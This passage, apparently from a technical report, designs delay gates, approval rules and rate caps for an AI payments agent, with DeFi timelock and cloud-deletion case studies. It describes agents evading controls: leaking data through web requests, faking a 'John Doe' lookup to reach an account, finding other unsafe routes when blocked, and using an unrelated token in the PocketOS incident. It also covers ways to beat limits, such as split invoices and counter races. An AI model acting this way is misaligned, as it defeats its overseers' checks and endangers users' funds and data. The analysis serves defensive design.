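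The council can do more than freeze funds. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced one of the system's core programs, froze the funds and restored the original program in a single step. A group that can replace core programs immediately could also do a lot of harm, so an emergency route needs its own limits.

The company can let an agent revoke a stolen key or suspend outgoing payments immediately, since neither action sends money. But a deceived agent could then shut down the accounts department by suspending everything. To limit the damage, a suspension could lapse after 24 hours unless a person confirms it, and anything permanent should still need approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists permanently blocking a bank account among such actions.

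Some payments are urgent too, such as when a hosting company will cut off service at noon. The company could let two people release a payment after 15 minutes. This adds a second commit edge to the automaton and makes the original guarantee false. The company can still guarantee that every payment has waited four hours or has two approvals. The agent must not be able to start an early release or supply either approval, because fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent. Limiting the number of early releases each month and alerting a third person to each one would make abuse easier to notice.

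### Cancel or proceed by default

The main argument for cancelling is that the company asked for a review because it did not trust the agent to decide alone. Microsoft reasons that an unimportant action would not have needed escalation. Cancelling also protects the money when the notice never arrives, the reviewer is ill or an attacker blocks the veto. The company can usually pay the supplier a day or two later, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

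The argument for proceeding is that cancelling lets an absent reviewer block legitimate business. With the four-hour window and average response time used earlier, one genuine payment in seven would expire unanswered. Staff who kept having to resubmit invoices might well ask for a way around the gate. Proceeding also makes the reviewer responsible for objecting. British law gives that responsibility to the National Crime Agency, which received more than 57,000 money-laundering requests in 2023/24 and only has to answer the ones it refuses. Agno recommends automatic approval where the risk is low and delays are costly.

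When the window ends without an answer, comparing expected costs can settle many cases. Let K be the cost of cancelling a genuine payment. Proceeding costs pL on average, and cancelling costs (1 − p)K. With p = 0.01 and L = $50,000, cancelling is cheaper if K is below about $505. A late fee would usually be less than that, but losing an important supplier would cost far more.

This assumes that unanswered payments are no more likely to be fraudulent than others. Suppose instead that fraudsters time their invoices so that nobody answers, while one genuine payment in seven goes unanswered. Then about 7% of the unanswered payments are fraudulent, rather than 1%, and cancelling is cheaper for any K up to about $3,700.

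The default can also depend on the stakes. In Britain, a refusal in a money-laundering case lapses after the waiting period, but in a terrorist-financing case it lasts until the agency grants the request.

Cancelling is the safer default for a $50,000 payment to a payee the company has never paid. It also lets the company separate the minimum delay from the deadline for an answer. The payment could go out at 14:00 if someone has approved it, and expire only after 24 working hours if nobody has. A reviewer who first sees the request on Monday morning can still approve a genuine invoice from Friday evening.

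## Which actions wait, and how many may pass

A four-hour wait before every tool call would make the agent useless, so the company has to decide which actions wait. It also has to limit how many take effect once their wait is over, because the delay doesn't limit their number.

### Sorting actions by how well someone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes. The table's last column applies these classes to the payments agent.

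| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | act | read an invoice |
| R1, restorable | the agent puts back the exact earlier state | act, then notify | correct a private draft, with a saved copy |
| R2, compensable | a further step, at a known and limited cost | ask, or use a pre-approved budget | book a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
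| R3, hard to recover | another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | ask each time | change who can log in to the bank account |
| R4, irreversible | no recovery is possible | never act without a person | pay a new payee |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A payment fails the second condition because only the bank or the payee can send the money back.

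Researchers classify some actions differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent e-mail as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget what it said. The stricter class is better for deciding what to delay, because a correction doesn't help if the e-mail contained customers' bank details. Zhai and colleagues, too, class a settled payment as irreversible. They point out that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with its user's later instructions, no plan can satisfy those instructions. They suggest leaving irreversible steps until last.

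If the company took the classes from existing labels, different actions might wait for approval. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's provider attach hints, such as that the tool only reads data. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own classes for 481 tools, and the two disagreed for 118. For 61 tools, the difference decided whether a person had to approve the call. The hints would have let through 20 tools that the classes hold, and held 41 that the classes let through.

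Their classes are not a reliable standard either. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a stricter class. A company would do better to treat both sets of labels as a first draft and check the labels for the few dozen tools its agent uses.

Sorting by class alone also selects a lot of ordinary work for delay. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, and their policy triggered 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run. If each request meant a four-hour wait and the waits ran one after another, the average run would take more than six hours longer. The company will therefore want exemptions, such as letting payments under $5,000 skip the wait.

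### When an undo fails

The classes assume that an undo works, but Waghmare and Sufi tested cases where it didn't. In one test, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A merge that took out only the agent's edit preserved the later change, but if both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict.

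The result was similar for a database. The agent created a table, someone added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but lost the new row. Closing a browser tab was harder still to classify, because reopening it restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and didn't restore text from a richer editor in any of the three.

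These were small tests of particular claims, so they don't measure how often an undo fails in practice. But they show that under "act, then notify", someone needs to read the notice soon, because the longer a mistaken change stands, the more work other people will have built on it.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates several agents working on the same files or servers at once. Every tool has one part that saves whatever an undo will need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy. CoAgent discards this saved material when the agent's session ends, so it wouldn't help someone who discovers a mistake the next morning.

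CoAgent can't undo a payment or an external e-mail, so the developer tags those tools as unrecoverable. CoAgent ranks the agents when they start, and refuses an unrecoverable call until every agent with an earlier rank has finished. Suppose one agent is updating the supplier records while a second, ranked after it, pays invoices from them. If the second agent edits a file too early, CoAgent can undo the edit and redo it in the right order, but a payment has to wait until the records are final.

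That wait ends when an event occurs, whether after two seconds or two days, and no person needs to be involved. Before a commit, the company could require both that the other agents have finished and that four hours have passed.

### Harm before the commit point, and actions nobody listed

Delaying the payment doesn't prevent harm the agent causes before it. An agent can leak confidential data through an action that looks like R0, such as reading a web page, by putting the data into the address it requests, which sends it to whoever runs the site. Once the agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore assigns R4 to any call in that session that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

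This guard would have held the responsible action for approval in all 29 recorded attacks where that action could be identified, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that asks before every write. It added only nine requests across the 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches came from treating web reading as a possible leak, so the result is little evidence of how the guard would handle other kinds of attack.

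A lookup can do harm without sending anything. In an experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 instead, and the system gave it access to an account. The search changed no data, so a delay on consequential actions would not apply to it. This run had no checker, but in the versions that had one, the checker was instructed to approve all such searches.

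Waghmare and Sufi put every unrecognised call in R4, so a newly installed tool waits until someone has looked at it. For a known tool, their rules lower a call's class only when its arguments match a narrow form known to be safe. Lacking a dangerous word is not enough, because a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can call a function that changes it.

This default slows harmless new tools at first, which may tempt staff to label them hastily. Moving a tool to a class with no wait has the same effect as setting D to zero for that tool, so the change should itself wait. The default can hold only calls that reach the gate, so it depends on complete mediation, as the gate already does.

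### Why a delay does not limit the rate

Suppose the agent proposes 100 payments an hour from 10:00, each waits four hours, and nobody vetoes any. At 14:00, 400 payments are pending and none has gone out. After that, 100 leave every hour and 100 new ones arrive. By 10:00 the next day, the agent has proposed 2,400 payments and the gate has released 2,000.

The delay makes each action commit four hours later but doesn't reduce the number that commit per hour. In general, the number pending settles at the proposal rate multiplied by D, and the commit rate equals the proposal rate. Doubling D to eight hours would leave 800 actions pending, and 100 an hour would still commit.

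The company gains the first four hours. Someone who notices the backlog at 13:30 can freeze 350 payments before any money has moved. An alarm on the number of pending payments would make that much more likely, and it would take very little work to add because the gate already has the list.

### A minimum gap and a sliding cap

To limit the rate, the automaton needs a clock that all payments share. Call it y, reset it at every commit, and add y ≥ g to the guard on the commit edge. The full guard is then

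x ≥ 4 hours and y ≥ g,

where x is the payment's own clock. Any two commits are now at least g apart. If k commits fall within a period T, the first and last are at least (k − 1)g apart, so (k − 1)g ≤ T, and therefore

k ≤ ⌊T/g⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With g = 15 minutes and T = one hour, this gives five: a commit at 10:00, 10:15, 10:30, 10:45 and 11:00. The "+ 1" is there because the period can begin exactly at a commit. Over 24 hours the limit is 97.

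GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the documentation for its agent workflows, describes a 10-second wait between assignments of work to agents. Users can't turn this wait off. GitHub notes that assigning five agents takes about 40 seconds, because there are four waits between the five assignments.

The gap creates a new problem, because payments can now queue past their deadline. At 100 proposals an hour and one commit every 15 minutes, a payment proposed at 11:00 has 100 others ahead of it. It would leave at 15:00 the next day, 28 hours later, but a 24-hour deadline would cancel it first. A deceived agent could block payments to genuine suppliers just by proposing bogus ones, so the company also needs a limit on pending payments.

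A fixed gap also delays honest work that comes in bursts. Twenty invoices due at the end of the month would take 4 hours 45 minutes to go out, even if a reviewer had approved them all. A sliding cap is more flexible because it allows at most n commits in any period of length T, however they are spaced. With n = 5 and T = one hour, five payments can go out between 10:00 and 10:04, and the sixth has to wait until just after 11:00.

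A sliding cap needs more memory than a gap does. After those five commits, the sixth payment must wait until the first is more than an hour old, the seventh must wait for the second, and so on. The automaton therefore has to track five commit times, with one clock for each. It uses the clocks in rotation, so each commit resets the one that has run longest. From the sixth commit on, the guard requires that clock to read more than an hour.

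*Timed games and deterministic separability* (2020) studies a closely related rule, which compares the latest event with the one 2ᵏ places before it. An automaton that can guess which earlier event will matter can manage with 2k + 2 clocks, or 22 for k = 10. One that can't guess has to store the last 2ᵏ times, here 1,024, and the number of clocks grows accordingly. A gate can't guess, because it must decide on each payment when it comes due. The company also can't rely on software to find a smaller model. *Undecidable problems about timed automata* (Finkel, 2007) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether an automaton with two or more clocks could work with one fewer.

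Each extra clock makes the rule harder to verify, because it multiplies the number of regions. To enforce the rule, though, the gate can simply keep a list of the last n commit times and compare the oldest with the current time.

Some systems avoid the list by counting commits and resetting the count to zero every hour on the hour. This takes one clock and one counter, but it allows five payments at 10:59 and five more at 11:00. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for payments by AI agents, uses sliding limits for the day and the week but a calendar limit for the month. An agent that has spent one month's allowance could therefore start on the next at midnight on the last day, subject only to the daily and weekly limits.

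### Splitting a payment to stay under a threshold

Suppose the company exempts payments under $5,000 from the wait. A fraudster who wants $50,000 can send ten invoices for $4,999. Each one passes without the wait, and $49,990 leaves at once. The sliding cap spreads the loss over about an hour, which gives the company little protection.

The guard has to test a total instead of a single amount. For example, a payment could skip the wait only if all payments to the same payee in the last 30 days, including the new one, total less than $5,000. A first payment of $4,999 would still go out immediately, but a second would bring the total to $9,998, so it would wait.

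Clocks can't store such a total. The automaton can reset a clock to zero but can't set it to 4,999, and as Finkel notes, it can compare a delay with a constant but can't store the delay for later. Variables like the one that recorded human action in the payment model can store a number, but a sliding total also has to drop each payment when it becomes 30 days old, so the gate needs a list of payment amounts and times.

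The list must include pending payments. If the total counted only completed ones, the agent could propose all ten invoices in the same second, and the gate would compare each with a total of zero. Wang's protocol prevents this by reserving the amount when it approves a payment. It checks and reserves in a single step that no other request can interrupt, and releases a reservation only if the payment was never signed. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly reserves tool calls and computing resources, and if nobody can tell how much an operation used, it counts the full reserved amount as used. By the same rule, if the bank's reply to a payment gets lost, the gate should count the money as sent.

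Negative amounts must not lower the running total, either. An early version of Concordat, a system for running agents under fixed budgets, accepted them. According to *Concordat* (2026), an agent that handed a negative share of its budget to another agent ended up with more than it started with. Similarly, an invoice for minus $4,999 could lower a running total if the system doesn't reject negative amounts.

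A fraudster can also split payments across any category that the total doesn't combine, such as payees or currencies. Ten payees with one invoice each would evade a per-payee total. Wang's limits apply to each currency separately, so they never form a combined cap. The company can close the payee gap by adding a second total over all payees it has never paid before, and the currency gap by converting all amounts to dollars. Payments spread over time are harder to stop. An invoice for $4,999 every 31 days stays under the threshold indefinitely, and only an occasional audit of small payments would catch it.

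### One limit for all the agents

If each agent may send five payments an hour, three agents may send 15. An agent that can start other agents can raise its own limit at any time. GitHub's documentation gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. GitHub therefore lets a workflow assign work to only one agent by default.

A shared limit is easy to get wrong when agents run at the same time. Two agents can each read that one payment is left in the hour, and each send one. For *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), Sajjad Khan, who built SoundGate, collected 63 reports of agents overspending their budgets, 11 of which involved a race of this kind. When he reproduced the race in a test, agents sharing a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while those with a properly locked counter never did. The reported budgets paid for the use of AI models,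 but the fault would be the same with supplier payments.

Agents commonly share a limit in one of two ways. Concordat splits the limit, so an agent that passes work on gives up part of its own allowance, and the same allowance can't be used twice. Agent libOS counts every use against the agent that made it and each agent above it in the chain. Wang's protocol combines the two methods. Splitting needs less coordination but can leave one agent with allowance it doesn't need while another has run out.

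The company can more simply have the gate keep one count for the whole bank account, whichever agent or run a payment comes from, because every payment already passes through the gate. This leaves no exemptions to overlook. GitHub's limit on how often a user can start workflows, by contrast, exempts anyone with write access to the project unless the owner changes the setting. An agent working through an employee's account could inherit that exemption.

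### Setting the cap from the reviewers' capacity

A cap on commits protects the company's money, but reviewers still receive all 100 proposals an hour. Reducing their workload requires a cap on the payments that enter their queue.

The queueing formula from the section on reviewers can be turned round to find it. If a reviewer handles μ payments an hour and the company wants a share s of them decided within D hours, the arrival rate λ can be at most

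λ = μ − ln(1/(1 − s))/D.

If a reviewer handles ten payments an hour and 99% of checks must finish within four hours, this gives a cap of 8.8 payments an hour. If each check takes two hours because the reviewer has to telephone the supplier, no cap can meet the 99% target, since only 86% of checks finish in time even without a queue. An 80% target would allow about one payment every ten hours. With a window of 24 working hours instead of four, the same reviewer could take about one payment every three hours and still meet the 99% target.

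Suppose the company settles on eight payments an hour. The gate admits that many to the queue, and the rest wait outside it. Each payment's four-hour window starts when the gate admits the payment, not when the agent proposes it. Otherwise the window could run out before the payment reached the reviewer's screen.

Wang acknowledges that AESP lacks such a limit and describes an attacker who triggers 50 review requests in half an hour so that the reviewer starts approving them unread. With the cap, those 50 requests would take more than six hours to enter the queue. But genuine payments would have to wait behind them, so each agent should also have a smaller allowance of its own, and the gate could suspend an agent that far exceeds it.

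The cap on money depends on how much the company can afford to lose before anyone notices. If at most $100,000 may leave in any 24 hours, a fraud that runs through a 64-hour weekend can take no more than $300,000, because three such periods cover the weekend. The cap still allows the full amount to leave at once. Wang points out that if a rule allows payments only during certain hours, an agent can queue them for the moment those hours begin and spend the day's remaining budget within seconds. Also requiring a gap of a few minutes between commits would prevent that.

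### What blocking does to the rest of the task

Holding or refusing an action affects what the agent does next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, reports a study in which agents completed under 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even though 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

In the study that produced the "John Doe" search, Sah and colleagues ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In one version the model acted freely. In another, the same model also planned each step, checked each proposed action against the company's rules, and sent rejected actions back for revision. A task counted as safe only if the agent never broke a rule.

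| Model and tasks | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, with checker | Completed unsafely, no checker | Completed unsafely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The agents hardly ever completed a task safely, even when nothing blocked them. In these figures, the share of tasks completed safely (SSR) stayed the same or rose slightly with enforcement, although the survey lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR".

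The 94% figure is also doubtful. It comes only from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, and the paper describes it in one place as a share of actions and in another as a share of runs. The share of those tasks completed unsafely barely changed, which is hard to explain if the checker stopped nearly all the violations, unless it missed the kind that mattered. Over 93% of the model's violations on those tasks were invented customer or order numbers, which Sah and colleagues say this type of checker struggles to recognise.

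As for other unsafe routes, the "John Doe" run had no checker, so the agent wasn't reacting to a block. Sah and colleagues report that the agent looped or stalled after nearly 85% of interventions. Agents still completed 18.7% of tasks in which the checker rejected something and no other error occurred, compared with 21.3% of tasks with no rejection or error.

Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one unreplicated study in a narrow domain. The models are also small and dated. *From Evidence to Action* (October 2026) tests agents that must gather the required evidence before each consequential action. The best combination of model and software handled 67.2% of cases entirely correctly. The test is too different for a direct comparison, but its result suggests that the 5% ceiling is due to the models Sah and colleagues chose.

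It is still true, more narrowly, that a checker that rejects bad steps doesn't make an unsafe agent work safely. Other evidence better supports the idea that a blocked agent will look for another way. The PocketOS agent, for example, responded to a credential problem by using a token from an unrelated file.

Sah and colleagues tested rejections, not delays. An agent has less reason to look for another route when its payment is on hold than when the gate has refused it, provided the gate's reply makes the difference clear. "On hold until 14:00, do not resubmit, continue with the next invoice" is better than an error message, which the agent may treat as a fault to fix. To check whether this works, the company can compare runs with and without the delay, counting the tasks that finish safely and the attempts to pay by another route, since the number of payments on hold doesn't measure either.

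## Waiting periods already in use, and what they have prevented

Enforced delays are older than AI agents. Blockchain services, cloud providers, banks and phone makers all use them, and some have faced attackers who stood to gain tens of millions of dollars. Hardly anyone seems to have measured how much harm these delays prevent, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

### A standard timelock contract

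A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Many hold their users' money, and an administrator can change how they work. A timelock is a smart contract that takes over the administrator's role, so every privileged action has to pass through it and wait. It closely resembles the payment gate, except that anyone can see which actions are pending.

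OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes a version that many projects use. An action goes through it as follows:

1. An account with the proposer role schedules the action. The timelock computes a hash of the details, such as the target contract, the amount and the command. It then stores the time at which the action may run, which is the current block's timestamp plus a delay no shorter than the set minimum.
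2. While the action waits, any account with the canceller role can cancel it. OpenZeppelin gives this role to every proposer automatically.
3. After the delay, an account with the executor role submits the same details again. If their hash matches a scheduled action that is ready, the timelock runs the action and marks it as done, so it can't run twice.

When the delay ends, the action stays ready until an executor runs it, and some projects let anyone run it. As a timed automaton, the timelock has a guard but no invariant. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a newer version that adds a grace period, after which the action expires. In both versions a scheduled action needs no further approval, so the timelock is a veto window.

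OpenZeppelin says the delay gives a project's team time to react if an attacker takes over an administrator's account, and gives users time to withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect. The payments company has no equivalent option, because its money is at risk until someone stops the payment.

Changes to the minimum delay must also go through the timelock and wait. In August 2021, a security researcher found a way to bypass this wait. When an executor submitted several commands as a batch, the timelock ran them before checking whether the batch had waited long enough, and undid everything if it hadn't. An attacker with the executor role could therefore submit commands that set the minimum delay to zero, gave the attacker the proposer role and scheduled the same batch with no delay, so that the batch passed the check.

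OpenZeppelin and its partners found 316 deployed copies of the contract. Anyone could have taken over nine of them, though none of the nine had assets at risk. The fix added a check before the first command. OpenZeppelin reports that its tests cover every line of this contract, but that doesn't mean they try every order of events, as a model checker would.

The only known use of the bug was defensive. One project's team used it to make a repair without waiting out the timelock.

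### Beanstalk: a full day's wait, and no one stopped the theft

Beanstalk was a service on the Ethereum blockchain that issued BEAN, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. Depositors could vote on proposals, and a proposal that passed could run any code, including code that moved the deposits.

A normal Beanstalk vote took about a week, according to Team Loan Rangers' *The Beanstalk $BEAN exploit* (2023), a student presentation. Beanstalk also had a faster route, a function called `emergencyCommit`. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, it required a proposal to be active, not yet executed, at least 24 hours old, and backed by two-thirds of the voting power.

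The attack took two days in April 2022:

- **April 16.** The attacker bought about 213,000 BEAN and deposited them, which gave the right to make proposals. Proposal 19 was a donation of $250,000 to Ukraine, with $10,000 for the proposer. Proposal 18 pointed to a blockchain address for its code, but the address was empty.
- **The next 24 hours.** Both proposals were public, and the attacker had nowhere near two-thirds of the votes.
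- **April 17, about 12:24 UTC.** In a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, converted it into tokens that carried votes and deposited them. This gave the attacker about 79% of the voting power. The transaction also placed the missing code at the empty address and called `emergencyCommit`. The code sent the deposits to the attacker, who repaid the loan.

The loan was a flash loan, which needs no security because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction if the borrower doesn't repay within it.

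Most reports put the loss from the Beanstalk attack at about $182 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million in non-Beanstalk assets. The larger figure appears to include Beanstalk's own tokens, and BEAN lost 90% of its value after the attack.

Proposal 18 was therefore public for the full day without revealing what it would do. Some accounts obscure this. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023), for example, describes a single proposal that hid the theft behind the donation. The students and the security specialist Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, both describe two proposals, and they found that the harmful one had no code to read when the attacker submitted it.

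Beanstalk's developers noticed something unusual but didn't realise that an attack was under way. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* quotes them as saying at a public meeting afterwards, "We thought it was very strange." As the contract's owners, they had the power to pause Beanstalk and shut off voting, but they did so only in the hours after the theft. By then they could only ask for the money back, and Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, reports that they offered the attacker a reward for returning 90% of it.

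So the developers had time, a warning sign and a way to intervene, but they could not tell what the proposal would do. A longer wait would not have helped, since the attacker could have left the address empty until just before the wait ended. Beanstalk could have prevented this by refusing any proposal whose code was not yet in place. The equivalent for the payment is a gate that doesn't start the four-hour clock until it has the full account number and amount.

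Stephens points out that readable code doesn't always let reviewers catch an attack. In May 2023, an attacker used a routine-looking proposal to take control of the voting system of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The proposal contained a hidden self-destruct command that let the attacker wait until after the vote and then change what the proposal did.

### A delay that ends before the approval comes

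Beanstalk shared another flaw with the payment rule, because both count the delay from the proposal, and an approval that comes after the delay has ended takes effect immediately. With a minimum delay and approval, the payment leaves at p + D, four hours after the proposal, or at a, the time of the approval, whichever is later. On Beanstalk's fast route, the 24 hours passed while the proposal had little support and looked harmless, and the votes and the theft then came in a single transaction.

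Someone who stole a reviewer's signing key could wait until after 14:00 and then approve the company's $50,000 payment, which would leave at once. A reviewer who approved it by mistake at 15:00 would also have no time to withdraw the approval.

A second clock fixes this. Call it z, reset it at the approval, and let the commit edge require

x ≥ D and z ≥ E,

where E is a shorter wait that follows the approval. The payment then leaves at whichever of p + D and a + E comes later. With E set to one hour, an approval at 10:02 still releases the payment at 14:00, but an approval at 16:00 releases it at 17:00. The gate should tell the other reviewers about each approval, so that a false one can't pass unnoticed during that hour.

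Another theft shows the same gap. BonkDAO is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of a digital token vote on how to spend shared funds. According to Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*, an attacker submitted a proposal around June 30, 2026, that was presented as a reward for people who voted yes but contained a hidden instruction to empty the treasury. The attacker bought about $4.4 million in tokens to win the vote, and on July 6 the proposal took effect as soon as it passed. BonkDAO lost about $20 million, although anyone could have examined the proposal during the roughly six days before it took effect.

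Blockaid counts at least seven such takeovers between June and August 2026, with total losses of about $22 million, and names the lack of a delay after the vote as one cause. Blockaid sells software that checks transactions before they go through. Its list contains only attacks that succeeded, so it can't show how many attacks a timelock would have stopped.

In the largest recent case, Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost an estimated $285 million on April 1, 2026. The security firm Halborn reports that Drift's Security Council, which controlled its administrative functions, had removed its timelocks a few days earlier. The attackers already held approved transactions that gave them the powers they needed, and they made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes. Drift said the attack led to a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers, according to Garcia (2026). Anyone who removes a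 delay should therefore cancel every approval given while the delay was in force and ask for new ones.

### Two interventions, and the power to cancel

Yam Finance, a small cryptocurrency service, stopped an attack on its treasury, then worth about $3.1 million. In July 2022 someone submitted a proposal that would have given them control of the treasury. They submitted it through another contract to make it harder to notice. The proposal already had the minimum number of votes when the team found and cancelled it.

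Reports differ on how quickly Yam's team reacted. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) says the attack began on July 7 and the team detected it two days later. Coinspeaker's *Yam Finance Foils Governance Attack Seeking to Control $3 Million Treasury*, which follows Yam's preliminary report more closely, describes the July 7 activity as normal and dates the malicious contract and the vote to July 9, so the team may have reacted within hours. In both accounts, the team acted before the proposal could take effect.

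Yam's attacker had not published readable source code for the contract, so the team faced much the same problem as Beanstalk's developers. The outcome may have differed because Yam had seen a similar attempt in December 2021. Likewise, a reviewer who has seen one fake invoice may be quicker to cancel the next.

At Compound, the lending service whose delay held up a repair in 2021, people understood a disputed proposal but had no way to cancel it. Proposal 289, from July 2024, would have moved 499,000 COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment scheme controlled by the Golden Boys, a group of large token holders led by a pseudonymous trader called Humpy. Opponents accused the group of trying to take over Compound's voting. This was the third proposal of its kind since May, and *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that members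 had posted warnings on Compound's forum.

The proposal passed on July 28, and nobody had the authority to veto it before it took effect, so Compound negotiated. According to Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*, it proposed paying 30% of its current and future reserves to people who locked up their COMP tokens. Humpy had requested this in return for giving way. Unchained reports that the Golden Boys agreed to rescind the proposal, and Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) lists it as cancelled. The delay gave both sides time to make a deal, but an anonymous thief would have had little reason to accept one. A later proposal would have given someone the power to cancel malicious proposals that had already passed.

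That power has to be independent of the process it checks. ENS, which provides readable names for Ethereum addresses, holds each passed proposal for two days. Token holders could vote to cancel it, but an attacker with enough votes to pass it could also block the cancellation. ENS therefore gave a separate Security Council a veto, which was due to expire on July 24, 2026. Voters rejected one proposal for a two-year renewal, according to avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*.

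A public vote also involves fewer people than it may seem to. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 DAOs in which token holders can delegate their votes. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated voting power. In about two-thirds of the 38 DAOs where it could be tested, one delegate could supply the minimum vote for a valid decision alone. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove anyone has captured these DAOs. But it means a successful vote is weak evidence that many people have read the proposal.

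### Delayed deletion in cloud services

Cloud providers delay some deletions because nobody can reverse them. Deleting an AWS encryption key usually makes all data encrypted with it unreadable, so AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days before deletion, with 30 as the default. An authorised user can cancel the deletion during the wait. Huawei Cloud's *Why Cannot I Delete a CMK Immediately?* describes a similar rule with a wait of 7 to 1,096 days.

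The AWS design is useful because the key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. Software that still needs the key starts to fail, which gives the people who depend on that software a reason to find out why. The customer can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key. These signals expose a mistaken deletion while it is still reversible, so nobody has to read a list of pending deletions. Cancelling the deletion leaves the key disabled, according to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*, so the customer must also switch it back on.

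This warning can miss some uses of a key. Some keys come in pairs, with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it. People who have downloaded the public key can keep using it during the wait without getting an error or notice. Once the private key is deleted, nobody can read what they sent. Software that has already unlocked its data may also keep running for a while, so a seven-day wait could end before anything fails.

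Scheduling a deletion has an immediate effect, so an attacker could also schedule one just to interrupt a service. An interruption is much better than losing the data, but the people who can schedule a deletion need as much scrutiny as those who can cancel one.

Railway is the clearest example of a provider extending a delay in response to damage by an AI agent. After the PocketOS incident, it extended its 48-hour delay to its API. Abdelwahab says Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. This matters because a customer who notices that a volume is missing will look for the backups next. The agent's token gave it access to the customer's entire account, although Railway offers tokens limited to a single project.

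Neither AWS nor Railway reports how many deletions customers have cancelled during the wait. That count would be easy to collect but would overstate the benefit, since some customers would have had other copies of the data.

### Payments, phones and the law

Since October 30, 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed British banks to delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. A payment must normally arrive by the end of the next business day, but the bank can take until the end of the fourth business day to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and explain why, and when the delay ends it must decide whether to make the payment.

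Unlike the company's four-hour rule, this delay applies only to payments that already look suspicious, so most customers never have to wait. It also can't stop fraud that the bank's first check misses. And when the bank contacts the customer, the fraudster may already have deceived them, and they may insist that the payment is genuine.

Singapore's major retail banks use a simpler trigger. Since October 2025 they have rejected or held for 24 hours digital transfers that would, within a day, take more than half the money out of an account with at least S$50,000. The rule adds up a day's transfers, so splitting a large payment doesn't get around it. No published figures seem to show how much fraud either country's delay has prevented on its own.

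Apple's Stolen Device Protection, introduced in January 2024, guards against a thief who has both an iPhone and its passcode. When the phone is away from familiar places such as the owner's home, anyone changing the Apple Account password must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan. The owner can use that hour to mark the phone as lost from another device. If the owner does nothing, the thief still can't make the change without the second scan. No one seems to have published a measurement of this protection's effect either.

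No law in force appears to require a waiting period before an AI agent's actions take effect. The closest requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets no minimum time for review. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, but probably not an agent that only pays suppliers' invoices. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act originally applied these rules from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

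### Who was watching, and what they could see

| Case | Who could intervene | What they could see | If they did nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | the developers | a proposal without its code | the proposal still needed votes, which the attacker borrowed | about $77 million stolen |
| Yam Finance, 2022 | the team | a proposal with unverified code | the proposal could pass | cancelled in time |
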